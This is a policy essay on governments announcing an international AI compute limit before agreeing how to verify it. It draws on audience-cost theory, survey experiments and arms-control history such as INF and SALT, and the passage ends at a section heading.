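# Announcing an AI Agreement Before Its Verification Is Settled

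## The steps of an agreement and the orders they can take

An international limit on AI computing power would be an agreement between governments to restrict the hardware that developers use to build and run AI systems. People in the field call both this hardware and the amount of calculation it performs "compute". Those who propose a limit worry that AI capabilities may advance faster than people's ability to control them, and that a country that slowed down alone would fall behind.

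The second worry has the structure of the prisoner's dilemma from game theory. Two rivals would both rather hold back together than race each other, but each does best by racing while the other holds back, and worst by holding back alone. If neither can see what the other is doing, both race. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, argues that effective checking can turn this kind of deadlock into a workable compromise, since a state will often refuse to bind itself unless it knows that the other side is bound too.

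An agreement therefore contains two bargains, one about the limit and one about the checking, and governments can publish the first before they have settled the second. Early publicity could change what publics, rival governments and AI firms expect. It could also make weak monitoring easier or harder for governments to accept. Leaders who have taken credit for a limit may settle for thin checks rather than admit that the deal has failed, or their opponents may hold them to the public promise. The public would certainly take an interest in a limit. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) quotes an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast.

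### What a compute limit would restrict

Governments could cap the number of AI chips in a country or the size of its data centres, which house thousands of these chips. They could also set a training threshold, a number of computing operations above which developers must declare a training run, open it to monitoring, or not carry it out. A training run is the long calculation that produces a model. Answering users' requests with the finished model is a separate activity called inference. Computing operations are usually counted in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single piece of arithmetic.

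The size of a training run, measured in operations, is roughly the number of chips times their useful speed times the duration. A hypothetical cluster of 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and working at 40% of that speed, performs about 10^25 operations in thirty days. A thousand of the same chips would need three hundred days. A threshold of 10^25 operations covers both runs on paper, while a cap on the size of data centres might miss the slower one.

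In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose instead to restrict how AI companies divide their compute. Companies would keep their chips but shift them away from research that makes models more capable. In their worked example, that research takes 66% of a company's compute without the scheme. With the scheme, it takes 20% and serving customers takes 51%.

All of these rules use compute as a stand-in for the systems' capabilities, which are what governments care about. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* makes the case for this approach. Current techniques for examining a model's inner workings are too poor to prove much to another party. Chips are physical objects that people can count and withhold, advanced AI needs a great many of them, and one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. Algorithms and data have none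 of these properties, because anyone can copy them.

A limit on compute constrains capability less over time, because better algorithms extract more capability from the same compute. The parties could keep to the limit while their systems went on improving. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, would rather block the training or release of models that pass set capability thresholds without corresponding gains in safety, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Such a rule avoids this problem, but a foreign government would have to trust tests of the model itself, which is harder than trusting a count of chips.

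### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Monitoring means collecting information about what a party is doing. For a compute limit, the obvious information to collect is the number of chips, their location and their energy use. A government can learn some of this without its rival's help, by using satellite images and intelligence work to estimate how much computing and power infrastructure the rival is building. But it cannot reliably learn from outside which calculations the chips perform, and the same chips can train a forbidden model or serve ordinary customers.

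A training threshold needs cooperation that a cap on large buildings may not. Developers could notify a government or an international body before a large training run, and the companies that rent out computing power could check for that notice before granting access. The UN Scientific Advisory Board considers this arrangement technically feasible. Governments could also agree to on-site inspections by foreign or international inspectors at facilities the agreement covers, or to devices that report on how the hardware is running.

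Verification follows monitoring, and means using the monitoring data to judge whether a party is keeping its obligations. Harack and colleagues call both activities "verification", but the distinction matters here because two governments can look at the same data and reach different verdicts.

Enforcement is the response to a party that breaks its obligations. In arms control, it has seldom involved a court. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, conclude from the historical record that states mostly comply because they fear a response in kind. Before ratifying the 1925 Geneva Gas Protocol, Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that it would cease to bind them if any one country failed to comply. With AI, suppliers can also penalize a violator by refusing to sell or rent it chips, but only if it still depends on those suppliers.

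Much of the equipment for checking computations does not yet exist in a form that rivals would trust. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data-centre computations would be unverifiable if governments introduced them today, but verifiable after five years of serious effort. New checking features inside AI chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's stock. Nobody can inspect the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so rivals could still suspect hidden functions. Separate devices attached to the network might take only months to build, but their cost and difficulty at scale are still unknown. For hardware-based checks between states, the UN Scientific Advisory Board reports expert estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. Because these estimates vary so widely, a government that announced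 a training limit now could not honestly tell its public when full monitoring would start.

Better devices would not remove the political obstacle. Lamberth and Scharre cite the scholars Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman on a trade-off in all arms control: the openness that reassures one side about compliance may also show it weaknesses to exploit. A government would be reluctant to admit foreign inspectors to a data centre that does work for an intelligence agency. Because of the engineering problems and the need for secrecy, negotiating verification is likely to take longer than negotiating the limit, so governments might be tempted to announce an agreement before settling verification.

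### Six steps

When news reports speak of governments "reaching a deal", they may mean any of six different acts.

1. Announcing: the parties state publicly that they have agreed, or mean to agree, on a limit. The statement need not bind them in law.
2. Agreeing the limit: negotiators fix the number, what it applies to, and the date from which it counts.
3. Agreeing verification: they fix who may look at what, how often and with which equipment, and what would count as evidence of a breach.
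4. Ratifying: a legislature or other domestic authority approves the text, and the state becomes legally bound.
5. Starting monitoring: declarations begin to arrive, inspectors make their visits and the devices switch on.
6. Enforcing: the parties respond to a breach.

The steps are numbered for convenience and can happen in a different order. Governments often announce an agreement when they have only a framework, a published outline that leaves details, frequently including verification, to later talks. Some agreements skip steps. Lamberth and Scharre find that legal status seems to have made little difference to whether arms control succeeded, and they count the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement that restricts missile exports, among the successes. Some agreements also do without formal inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for it, but the bans on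 landmines and cluster munitions do not. Under the SALT agreements of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union relied on their own intelligence to monitor each other's missile forces.

Agreeing on a limit means defining what it counts as well as choosing a number. Before the First World War, governments had banned poison gas only when it came from projectiles, so the wording allowed the German army to release chlorine from canisters at the Second Battle of Ypres. A training threshold that counts operations per run has a similar loophole, because a developer can split one run into several and claim that each falls below the threshold. A limit announced before "run" is defined may therefore restrict less than the public thinks.

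There is also a gap between agreeing on verification and starting monitoring. For AI this gap could be long, because negotiators might agree to use devices that engineers have not yet built. The interim period is the time from the announcement to the start of working monitoring. During this period the limit is public, but the parties have only partial means of checking whether anyone is complying.

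### Three orders

Governments can arrange these steps in three broad ways, which differ in where the announcement falls relative to verification.

The parties can settle verification before they announce anything. Leaders can then explain, when they announce a limit, how they would catch a cheat. But talks about inspection may drag on or collapse while the training that everyone wanted to limit continues. Progress on verification can also make a deal possible. Harack and colleagues credit new ways of verifying missiles late in the Cold War with widening the options for arms control and eventually enabling the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987.

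The parties can also announce an agreement first and negotiate how to verify it afterwards. This lets leaders commit publicly and quickly, while the political will lasts. But until verification is settled, which could take any length of time, the public may believe in a limit nobody can check, and negotiators may be under pressure to accept whatever monitoring is on offer.

In a staged agreement, obligations and checks come into force together in steps, each depending on earlier ones. Governments might first declare their large data centres, then admit inspectors to them, and accept a training threshold only once the inspections work. Neither side has to risk much on an untested system, but the process could stall at an easy early step and never reach the restrictions that matter.

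A staged agreement can also begin with a public announcement, so it can be hard to tell apart from announcing first. The difference is that a party to a staged agreement does not owe the next restriction until it has received the promised checks, whereas a government that has announced a full limit first has already told the world that it will comply.

### What makes monitoring weak

Whether monitoring is weak depends on what it should catch. Three useful measures are the size of violation it can detect, how likely it is to detect one of that size, and how soon it does so. A system that always detects a new site of 100,000 chips but usually misses one of 5,000 is strong for a limit on giant data centres but weak for a low training threshold.

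The chance of ever detecting a secret training run is easy to confuse with the chance of detecting it in time. Suppose a monitor has a 10% chance of detecting a run each month, independently of other months. The probability of detection within n months is 1 − 0.9^n, or 27% after three months and 72% after a year. But the invented cluster described earlier finishes its run in thirty days, so the chance of catching it in time is only 10%, and detecting it later does not undo the training.

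Dean and Larsen offer a real proposal whose error can be compared with the yardstick. They concede that their baseline method of auditing a company's compute is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. By their own estimate, additional measures could let auditors hold the error to about 6% even then. Whether 6% is small depends on the total. If 6% of the computing time in a fleet of a million chips went unaccounted for, that would equal 60,000 chips working full time, and that many of the invented chips above could complete the 10^25-operation run in five days.

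Governments have to decide whether such a margin is acceptable by weighing extra certainty against its cost in money, delay and exposed secrets. Arms-control specialists call the level they choose adequate verification. Technical facts inform that choice, but it is a political judgement. Early publicity could change the judgement without improving the monitoring. The yardstick makes such a change visible, because a government that first demands detection within a month and later accepts detection within a year has lowered its standard, whatever it calls the result.

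### The absence of a direct case

News coverage up to 4 December 2026 shows no two governments announcing a limit on AI compute or training. The United States and China had agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Their leaders also agreed in November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither side had explained how that would work in practice (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The November agreement was therefore announced before its verification was settled, but it concerns the command of weapons and does not limit compute.

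Other governments were still stating aims. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted the G20 group of large economies to agree a compact on AI in 2027 and included independent verification of AI development among his principles. A compute limit between the United States and China seemed further off. According to Hsiao (2026), in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*, President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, and even Amodei, who had proposed one, conceded that a verifiable limit between the two countries might not be achievable.

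The evidence on announcing a compute limit early is therefore indirect. It comes from theory, survey experiments, arms control over other technologies, and AI pledges that restrict something other than compute. The arms-control record is the richest of these, but it may transfer least well where AI verification is hardest. Inspectors can count missiles, but a training run is an activity that leaves the chips looking the same afterward.

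## How a public announcement changes expectations

Most research on public promises between states concerns threats of war. Any leader can claim to be serious, so a rival has little reason to believe the claim on its own. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, proposed that a leader's own public can make the claim believable. In his model, two governments confront each other publicly, and at each moment their leaders can attack, escalate or back down. A leader who backs down suffers an audience cost, a political penalty for breaking a public commitment, and the penalty grows as the confrontation continues.

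The argument applies fairly directly to compute. Suppose a president announces that no company in the country will carry out a training run of more than 10^25 operations. Voters, legislators, journalists and the rival government all hear the promise. If the president later allows a larger run and voters learn of it, some of them withdraw their support, because they now think the president is dishonest or incompetent, or because they think other governments will trust the country's promises less. The president can foresee this, and so has more reason to keep the promise than if it had been made in a private letter to the rival. The rival can foresee it too, and so should trust the public promise more than a private one.

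*The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard, 2011), a critique of the theory, separates two effects of a public commitment. The commitment can reveal what a leader already intended, since a leader who expected to break it would hesitate to run the risk. It can also change what a leader will do, by giving an undecided leader more to lose from backing down. The second effect is dangerous in a crisis. If both leaders commit themselves publicly before either learns how determined the other is, they can end up in a war that the stakes did not justify.

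All of this depends on voters learning of the breach. Slantchev (2006), in *Politicians, the Media, and Domestic Audience Costs*, modelled voters learning of it from politicians, who may distort the facts for advantage, and from the media, which may be noisy or biased. Potter and Baum (2010), in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication*, argue that audience cost theory implicitly assumes a free press, because without one the public has no reliable information about whether a leader's foreign policy has succeeded.

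This is a serious problem for a limit without monitoring. Suppose a leader would gain 2 units of advantage by secretly breaking the limit and would lose 10 units of support if the public found out. The expected gain exceeds the expected loss whenever the chance of exposure is below 20%. At the 10% monthly chance of detection assumed earlier, a thirty-day training run is worth the risk. But an employee or an electricity bill can also expose the run after it has ended. Over three months, the total chance of exposure passes 20%, and the risk is no longer worth taking. Detection may therefore deter a leader even if it would come too late to stop a forbidden model, provided the leader expects to still be in office when the public finds out.

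### Breaking the limit and failing to finish the deal

An announcement that two governments "have agreed to limit training and will settle inspections by the spring" contains two promises. A leader can break the first by exceeding the limit and the second by failing to conclude the deal. Audience-cost theory applies to both, but the two costs affect monitoring differently.

If an agreement promised for spring has no text by then, newspapers can report the failure without inspecting any data centres. If inspections are the last open issue, a leader can avoid that embarrassment by signing whatever checks the other side will accept. The prospect of embarrassment therefore pushes leaders towards weak monitoring.

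The consequences of breaking the limit can lead a leader to favor either weak or strong monitoring, depending on the leader's plans. A leader who wants to keep the option of cheating prefers weak monitoring because it lowers the chance of exposure. A leader who plans to comply has reasons to want strong monitoring. It can clear the country of false accusations, and if the rival cheats, it provides evidence that justifies leaving the agreement.

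In the interim, the first penalty is close and nearly certain, while the second is remote. Other things being equal, an early announcement should therefore make weak monitoring easier to accept. The exception is when a leader has explicitly promised a *verifiable* limit. Signing an agreement with weak checks would break that promise, and opponents could say so the same day. Publicity is only one of the factors that determine how much checking a government needs before it will sign, but leaders do control the wording of the announcement.

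### What the experiments found

Audience costs are hard to observe in history, because leaders who fear them avoid making promises they may have to break. Researchers therefore use survey experiments, in which they give randomly chosen groups different versions of a story and compare the groups' answers.

Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, ran such experiments in American opinion surveys. His respondents read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. In one version the president threatened to intervene and then did nothing, and in another the president stayed out from the start. The outcome was the same in both, so any difference in approval came from the broken threat. Tomz found an approval penalty for the broken threat across a wide range of conditions, and a larger one when the president had escalated further before backing down. Levy, McKoy and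 colleagues (2015), in *Backing Out or Backing In?*, put his basic penalty at 16 percentage points. They also report that 72% of his respondents disapproved because the president said one thing and did another.

Tomz tested threats to act, but a compute limit is a promise not to do something. Levy and colleagues tested both. In the summer of 2014 they recruited 2,226 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and divided them into six groups of roughly 370. Everyone read about the same kind of invasion. The president either threatened to send forces or said that the United States would stay out, and then either kept to that position or reversed it. In two groups, the president explained the reversal by citing new information and the agreement of military experts.

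| What the president said | What the president did | Explanation for the reversal | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will stay out | Stayed out | – | 51% |
| Will send forces | Stayed out | None | 29% |
| Will send forces | Stayed out | New information | 65% |
| Will send forces | Sent forces | – | 53% |
| Will stay out | Sent forces | None | 41% |
| Will stay out | Sent forces | New information | 51% |

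The president lost 22 points by backing out of a threat, compared with having stayed out all along (95% confidence interval 16 to 30). "Backing in", which means using force after promising not to, led to a loss of 12 points compared with having threatened force and then used it (4 to 19). Breaking a compute limit is more like backing in, so the 12-point loss is the relevant figure.

New information removed that penalty almost entirely. The remaining 2-point gap is too small to distinguish from zero. This suggests that a leader who abandoned a compute limit and produced evidence of foreign cheating might face very little penalty at home. Honest evidence of this kind would come from monitoring. Without monitoring, a leader could still claim to have secret intelligence, and the public would have few ways to judge the claim. The experiment did not test whether people would believe such a claim,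 because its story presented the information as real.

The sample behind the 12-point result was better educated than the country and younger, with 86% under 44, compared with 44% of American adults. Levy and colleagues reran the analysis on subgroups and got similar results, so this may not matter much. A stronger reason for caution is a replication run in July and August 2021 and reported in *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022), a preprint that had not been peer reviewed. Respondents again punished a president who backed out of a threat, but were no less supportive of one who backed in than of one who had behaved consistently. The best evidence that publics punish broken promises of restraint therefore consists of one positive result and one failed replication.

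Keeping a promise can be unpopular too. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, point out that Tomz did not compare the political penalty for backing down with the penalty for going to war, a comparison needed to tell which a leader would choose. A leader who keeps a compute limit could likewise be penalized for seeming to let a rival get ahead. American opinion on this depends on how pollsters ask the question. A RAND survey of 2,000 people, reported in *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, found strong agreement that it was important for the country to lead. When Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters in April 2026 to weigh that lead directly against regulation, a majority preferred stricter rules even if the country might lose its lead to China, according to Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even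 If It Means Falling Behind China)*. A president who broke a limit could therefore appeal to the public's desire to lead, while an opponent could appeal to its support for stricter rules.

### Audiences in China

An agreement with China would also need a credible Chinese promise. Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe ran two survey experiments in China, published as *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*. One used a hypothetical dispute over territory or waters, and the other selectively reminded respondents of recent events. Citizens disapproved more of government inaction when it followed an explicit threat to use force, but they approved of bluster, meaning vague threats that the government didn't act on.

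Li and Chen (2018) also found substantial disapproval of empty threats and commitments among 5,375 Chinese adults, who worried about the damage to their country's international reputation. Li and Chen describe several ways citizens can express that disapproval.

The experiments suggest that Chinese citizens are willing to punish a broken commitment once they know of it. Survey respondents learn of the breach from the researcher, but outside a survey, citizens would depend largely on government-controlled media, which is the condition that worries Potter and Baum. People who would object to a secret training run in a Chinese data centre might never learn of it. This problem is smaller in the United States, where the press is free but a classified computing project can stay hidden for years.

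### Does public support depend on verification?

If the public cared a great deal about verification, leaders would find it hard to announce a limit first and accept weak monitoring later. It is hard to find published experiments that vary only how well an arms agreement can be verified. The closest work by Sarah Kreps, a political scientist who studies arms control, is *The Ratification Premium* (2018), written with Elizabeth Saunders and Kenneth Schultz, which concerns who proposes a treaty. Presidents with a dovish reputation are less credible when they argue for arms reductions, but they can close that gap by winning the endorsement of informed legislators. This suggests that many voters judge an agreement by who vouches for it. A sceptical senator could then demand better inspections in return for an endorsement, even if few voters had asked for them.

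The polls show support for agreements and for oversight but don't separate the two. Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf found that 84–88% of the Americans they surveyed favoured arms-control talks with Russia and China, and that respondents knew little about specific agreements. In *Americans on Nuclear Weapons*, a University of Maryland poll, eight in ten wanted to extend New START, the 2010 treaty that capped American and Russian long-range nuclear warheads. But according to Voice of the People, which publishes such polls, respondents had first read a briefing that mentioned extensive verification and 18 on-site inspections a year for each side. Nobody asked a comparison group about the same treaty without inspections, so the result could reflect support for the inspections or for the warhead limits.

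Questions about AI have the same problem. CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland, found that 74% of Americans favoured a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons with an international agency to enforce it, down from 81% in 2024. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, found very strong support among 2,000 American adults for monitoring the most powerful AI systems. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used a better method, a conjoint experiment, which measures how much each feature of a policy matters to people by showing them packages whose features vary at random. Across seven countries, people generally preferred safety to innovation, public oversight to self-regulation by companies, and international rules to national ones. This is good evidence that people like oversight, but it doesn't show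 how many of them would reject a popular limit because its oversight was poor.

Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer, in *Commitment-Failures Are Unlikely to Undermine Public Support for the Paris Agreement*, surveyed about 3,000 people each in China and the United States. Both publics had strong preferences about how climate agreements were designed and what other countries contributed. But when the researchers gave randomly chosen respondents information about other countries' behaviour, evidence of failure seemed unlikely to undermine support. If the same held for compute, a limit could stay popular while the other side ignored it. Compute is a harder case, though, because exceeding a limit could help a country gain a military technology, whereas exceeding an emissions target does not.

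### Leaders prefer to leave themselves room

Snyder and Borghard doubt that audience costs matter much outside surveys. They reviewed crises since 1945, among them Suez, the Cuban missile crisis and the Iran hostage crisis, and found hardly any in which the fear of being caught in an inconsistency played a significant role. One reason is that leaders avoid clear commitments, warning of "grave consequences" without naming the consequence, the date or the trigger. If they back down, they can argue that the opponent's action was not the kind they had warned about, or that a minor gesture had fulfilled the threat.

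They also argue that publics care more about what a policy does than whether it matches what leaders said earlier. They found no case in which a dovish public punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. Where audience costs did appear, the public had usually wanted a hard line before the leader said anything.

An AI announcement could easily follow this pattern. "We will show restraint in frontier training" commits a leader to almost nothing. Even a numerical limit leaves room for excuses if nobody has defined a training run. Levy and colleagues suspect that similar ambiguity explains the smaller penalty they found for backing in, because respondents may have heard "we will stay out" as "we will stay out for now".

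The historical evidence is not decisive either. If leaders avoid promises that would be politically harmful to break, historians will seldom see a leader suffer for breaking one, even where the risk is real. Both sides of this dispute still expect a vague statement to bind less than a precise one. Vagueness also weakens the pressure to finish a deal. A leader who has announced only an intention to explore limits can abandon the talks over poor inspections with much less embarrassment than one who has announced a number and a signing date.

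### Commitments made before bargaining

Leaders sometimes want to limit their own options because doing so helps them bargain. Bahar Leventoğlu and Ahmer Tarar modelled this in *Prenegotiation Public Commitment in Domestic and International Bargaining* (2005). A negotiator who has publicly promised to obtain certain benefits, and who would suffer at home for getting less, can credibly refuse a lower offer, so the other side may concede more. But when both negotiators would suffer similarly at home, each has a reason to make a high demand, and together they are worse off than if neither had made a public promise.

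In a hypothetical example, two governments must divide 100 points of benefit from an agreement, and they would split it evenly if neither leader made a public demand. If only one leader publicly demands 60, that leader gets 60 and the other gets 40. If both demand 60, they still get 50 each, but each leader loses half a point of support at home for every point short of the promise. Each is 10 points short, so the deal is worth only 45 to each of them. This is again a prisoner's dilemma, because each leader does better by making the demand whatever the other does (60 beats 50, and 45 beats 40), yet both end up worse off than if neither had made it.

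A larger penalty at home turns the loss into deadlock. If each leader lost six points of support for every missing point, an even split would be worth 50 minus 60, or −10, to each. Both would rather let the talks fail, assuming that failure itself does them no harm.

In negotiating a compute limit, the two countries would bargain over terms such as whose facilities inspectors enter and how much they may see. One president might promise that no foreign inspector will ever enter an American data centre, and the other that there will be no limit without inspectors. Each hopes the promise will win a concession from the other side, but it also makes it harder for the leader who made it to concede. A joint announcement that the two countries will conclude a limit instead hurts both leaders if they fail to reach one. In the example, if each leader lost 20 points by walking away, both would take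 the bad even split at −10. Leaders who announced a limit jointly and then made separate promises about inspections would be under pressure both to reach a deal and to refuse concessions, and the result would depend on which promise their publics remembered.

Negotiators therefore have a reason to keep verification talks private, at least while positions are still changing. But private talks would exclude the people most likely to notice weak monitoring.

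### Reassurance instead of scrutiny

The arguments so far assume that the audience keeps watching, but the American political scientist Murray Edelman thought that it often stops. In *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964), he argued that a public act such as passing a regulatory law can satisfy people who feel threatened but have no organisation and little time to study the details. They take the law as a sign that someone is dealing with the threat, and can remain calm even if it changes little. The regulated industries, which have money at stake and staff to track the rules, stay involved and shape how officials apply them.

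If Edelman is right, announcing a compute limit would reassure the people who want one, and the pressure to finish the verification talks would fall just as the tedious work began. AI developers, chipmakers and intelligence agencies would keep attending. Leaders would then find it easier to accept weak monitoring because few people outside the talks would still be paying attention, rather than because they feared the embarrassment of failure. Smetana and colleagues found that Americans strongly favour arms-control talks but know little about the agreements. That fits Edelman's account, but it also fits a public that would react angrily to a well-publicised breach.

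To tell the accounts apart, researchers could measure whether people still follow the issue, contact their representatives about it and name it as a priority after an announcement. They could also measure how people react to bad news, such as a report that the inspection talks have lapsed. Audience-cost theory predicts that the report would lower the leader's approval. Edelman's account predicts that attention would drop before the report, which would then draw little reaction. A fall in attention alone would not prove Edelman right, since interest in most news fades. Attention would have to fall further among people who had heard of a limit than among similar people who had not.

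An experiment could do this on a small scale. Researchers could tell one group about a limit with working inspections, tell another about a limit whose inspections are still under negotiation, and tell a third nothing. Some weeks later they could measure each group's concern, then tell half of the second group that the negotiations had failed. Both accounts might be partly true. The public might relax after the announcement and punish the leader only if a scandal renews its attention.

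### What rivals, firms and investors would infer

A rival government would ask how a dishonest leader would have behaved. If a limit is popular and breaches are hard to detect, a leader who plans to cheat has nearly as much reason to announce one as a leader who plans to comply. Suppose the rival initially sees a 50% chance that the promise is sincere, and believes that a sincere leader would announce a limit 90% of the time and an insincere one 80% of the time. The announcement would raise its estimate of sincerity only to 53%. Now suppose that a sincere leader would admit inspectors early 60% of the time and an insincere one only 10% of the time. Seeing inspectors admitted would raise the estimate from 50% to 86%. These figures are invented, but they show that an announcement without monitoring carries little information because honest and dishonest leaders are almost equally likely to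 make it.

The rival may also fail to see the domestic risk the leader has taken. Snyder and Borghard conclude that authoritarian governments do not perceive audience costs in democracies the way the theory expects. A Chinese official might regard an American president's promise as a campaign statement, while American officials might doubt that Chinese citizens would hear of a breach.

Even a sincere announcement may not make an agreement credible. Moon and Souva (2016), in *Audience Costs, Information, and Credible Commitment Problems*, argue that audience costs can help when governments are unsure of each other's intentions, but should not, in theory, be expected to matter when the main obstacle is a credible-commitment problem. That problem arises when a government can't trust a promise because the other side may later have good reason to break it. A compute limit involves both problems.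 A leader may intend to comply in January but be tempted to break the limit in June, when a laboratory reports that one more large training run would give the country a decisive lead.

An international announcement does not by itself oblige companies to do anything, so AI firms would look for signs that the limit was about to bind them, such as a draft law, a licensing office, a budget for inspectors and a date from which operations count towards the limit. If they found none of these, they would probably conclude that the limit was some way off and might never arrive. They would also see that a company that held back voluntarily could not check whether its competitors were doing the same. A firm that still thought the limit was likely to arrive later might buy chips or train models early.

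Share prices would reflect these guesses. If a limit that was certain to bind would cut a chipmaker's value by 30%, and its shares fell 3% on the announcement, a simple reading is that investors gave the limit a one-in-ten chance of taking effect. Share prices could mislead, because a rush of orders before the limit took effect would raise the chipmaker's sales, and a cap might protect the largest AI developers from smaller competitors. It would be more informative to compare how far share prices moved on the day of the announcement and on the day governments published an inspection plan. A larger movement on the second day would suggest that investors had not taken the limit seriously until someone could check compliance.

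## How the standard of acceptable monitoring is set

An inspection plan has to satisfy both the government that wants assurance and the government that must let the inspectors in. What each will accept depends on the instruments, but also on how much damage an undetected training run would do and how badly each government wants the agreement.

### "Adequate" and "effective"

American officials in the 1970s called the verification of the SALT agreements "adequate". The Reagan administration, which accused the Soviet Union of repeated violations, asked for "effective" verification instead. Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, defined "effective" in a December 1987 speech, which appears in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988). Verification was effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond.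 Someone still has to decide which violations are significant and how much time a response needs.

Nitze was defending the INF Treaty, signed a week earlier, under which the United States and the Soviet Union would destroy their land-based intermediate-range missiles. He admitted that the Soviets might hide a missile. Only a right to inspect any place at any time might have prevented this, and the United States did not want to give Soviet inspectors the same right on American soil. But he argued that the Soviets could not test hidden missiles, train troops to use them or maintain their bases without being noticed, so the missiles would have little military value. This argument would be weaker for AI, because a secretly trained model needs no test range and its owners can copy it and run it in an ordinary data centre.

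Even the number of missiles was in dispute. The same CIA file contains a February 1988 newspaper report, citing unnamed sources, that Pentagon leaders had asked the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency to lower his estimate of the Soviet SS-20 force. A high estimate would have suggested that Moscow was keeping missiles it had not declared. If the report was right, officials were adjusting the evidence used to judge the treaty so that it would support the treaty.

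People also drew opposite conclusions from the same record of compliance. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* argued that Soviet violations had often been militarily significant. An American general who later headed the Strategic Air Command testified that the Soviets had complied with most of their treaties, according to the Los Angeles Times' *To Catch a Treaty Cheater*. The foreword to a 1985 study by the physicist Allan Krass suggests that such splits arise partly because arguments about verification often conceal disagreement about whether arms control is desirable at all. A government can also decide that an agreement is worth having despite poor verification. Officials who decide this should say so openly, according to advice published in the Foreign Service Journal in 2009.

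A weapon's danger only partly explains how strictly an agreement is verified. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored 31 arms-control agreements from 0 to 100 on the intensity of their verification. Agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but the Biological Weapons Convention scored only 19, while START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, scored 59. Wan and colleagues think the politics of each negotiation explain such outliers better than the weapons do. The scores are rough because the researchers chose the weights themselves, but the weighting probably doesn't explain a gap of 40 points.

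In *The Politics of Verification* (1999), the political scientist Nancy Gallagher follows the nuclear test-ban negotiations from Eisenhower to Clinton. The University of Maryland says she directed the Clinton administration's test-ban task force. According to the bookseller Mighty Ape's description of the book, the assumptions about verification that dominated American policy shaped domestic debate in ways that hindered stable agreement.

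How much monitoring a state requires also depends on whether it expects its rival to cheat. Jane Vaynman argues in her 2026 book on arms control that political upheaval inside a country can open the way to an agreement. States that already had an informal understanding tend to choose light monitoring, while those that expected deception take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification. The United States and China look more like the second group, so a lightly monitored limit on compute would be harder for them to accept.

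### Assurance and the exposure of secrets

A government could demand very intensive monitoring if this placed no burden on the other side. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain why the burden is usually heavy. In their mathematical model, one state may arm in secret and another may monitor it. Monitoring must be good enough to make secret arming not worthwhile. It must be better still when arming would succeed quickly or bring a large advantage, because the cheating state then has more to gain before anyone can respond.

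There is also a maximum amount of monitoring, because inspectors may learn where permitted weapons are and how to attack them. Past a certain point, the monitoring state would gain more by exploiting what it had learned than by keeping the agreement. The inspected state can foresee this and refuses to allow that much monitoring. A deal is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. Coe and Vaynman show that if monitoring revealed only cheating, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat.

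They find this pattern in several periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because the ships took years to build in open yards and spies could count them. The powers failed to agree on limits for air and land forces, which would have required inspections. Britain objected that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen. In the 1990s, Iraq obstructed inspections of presidential palaces and of the office that guarded Saddam Hussein, although it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. That office had also hidden the programmes, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Many American officials took the obstruction as proof of hidden weapons.

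The INF talks show that negotiators can ease the trade-off. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realized it could not accept them itself. In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, it proposed access to a single missile factory on each side. A sensor there could recognize a banned missile leaving the plant without revealing the details of permitted ones. Soviet leaders concluded that inspections would embarrass their military more than endanger it. The two governments were still arguing over inspections in the last stages, after they had settled the other terms.

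Coe and Vaynman disagree with Gallagher about how much domestic politics matters. They think domestic hawks are an obstacle only because the trade-off is severe, since each side refuses the inspections that would satisfy the other side's hawks. If Coe and Vaynman are right, better monitoring equipment would also reduce the political problem. But any opponents who simply dislike arms control would find another argument once better equipment had removed this one.

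For compute, the severity of the trade-off depends on what governments want to check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) separates the goal of finding AI chips from that of proving that known chips are not performing a large training run. Finding chips mostly reveals how much computing power a country has, while proving how they are not being used requires evidence about the work they are doing, which may be secret. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) catalogues more than 20 mechanisms and the open research problems, and looks for methods that protect company secrets, state secrets and personal data. Any method that did this reliably would increase the amount of monitoring the inspected side could accept.

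### Daley's feedback loop

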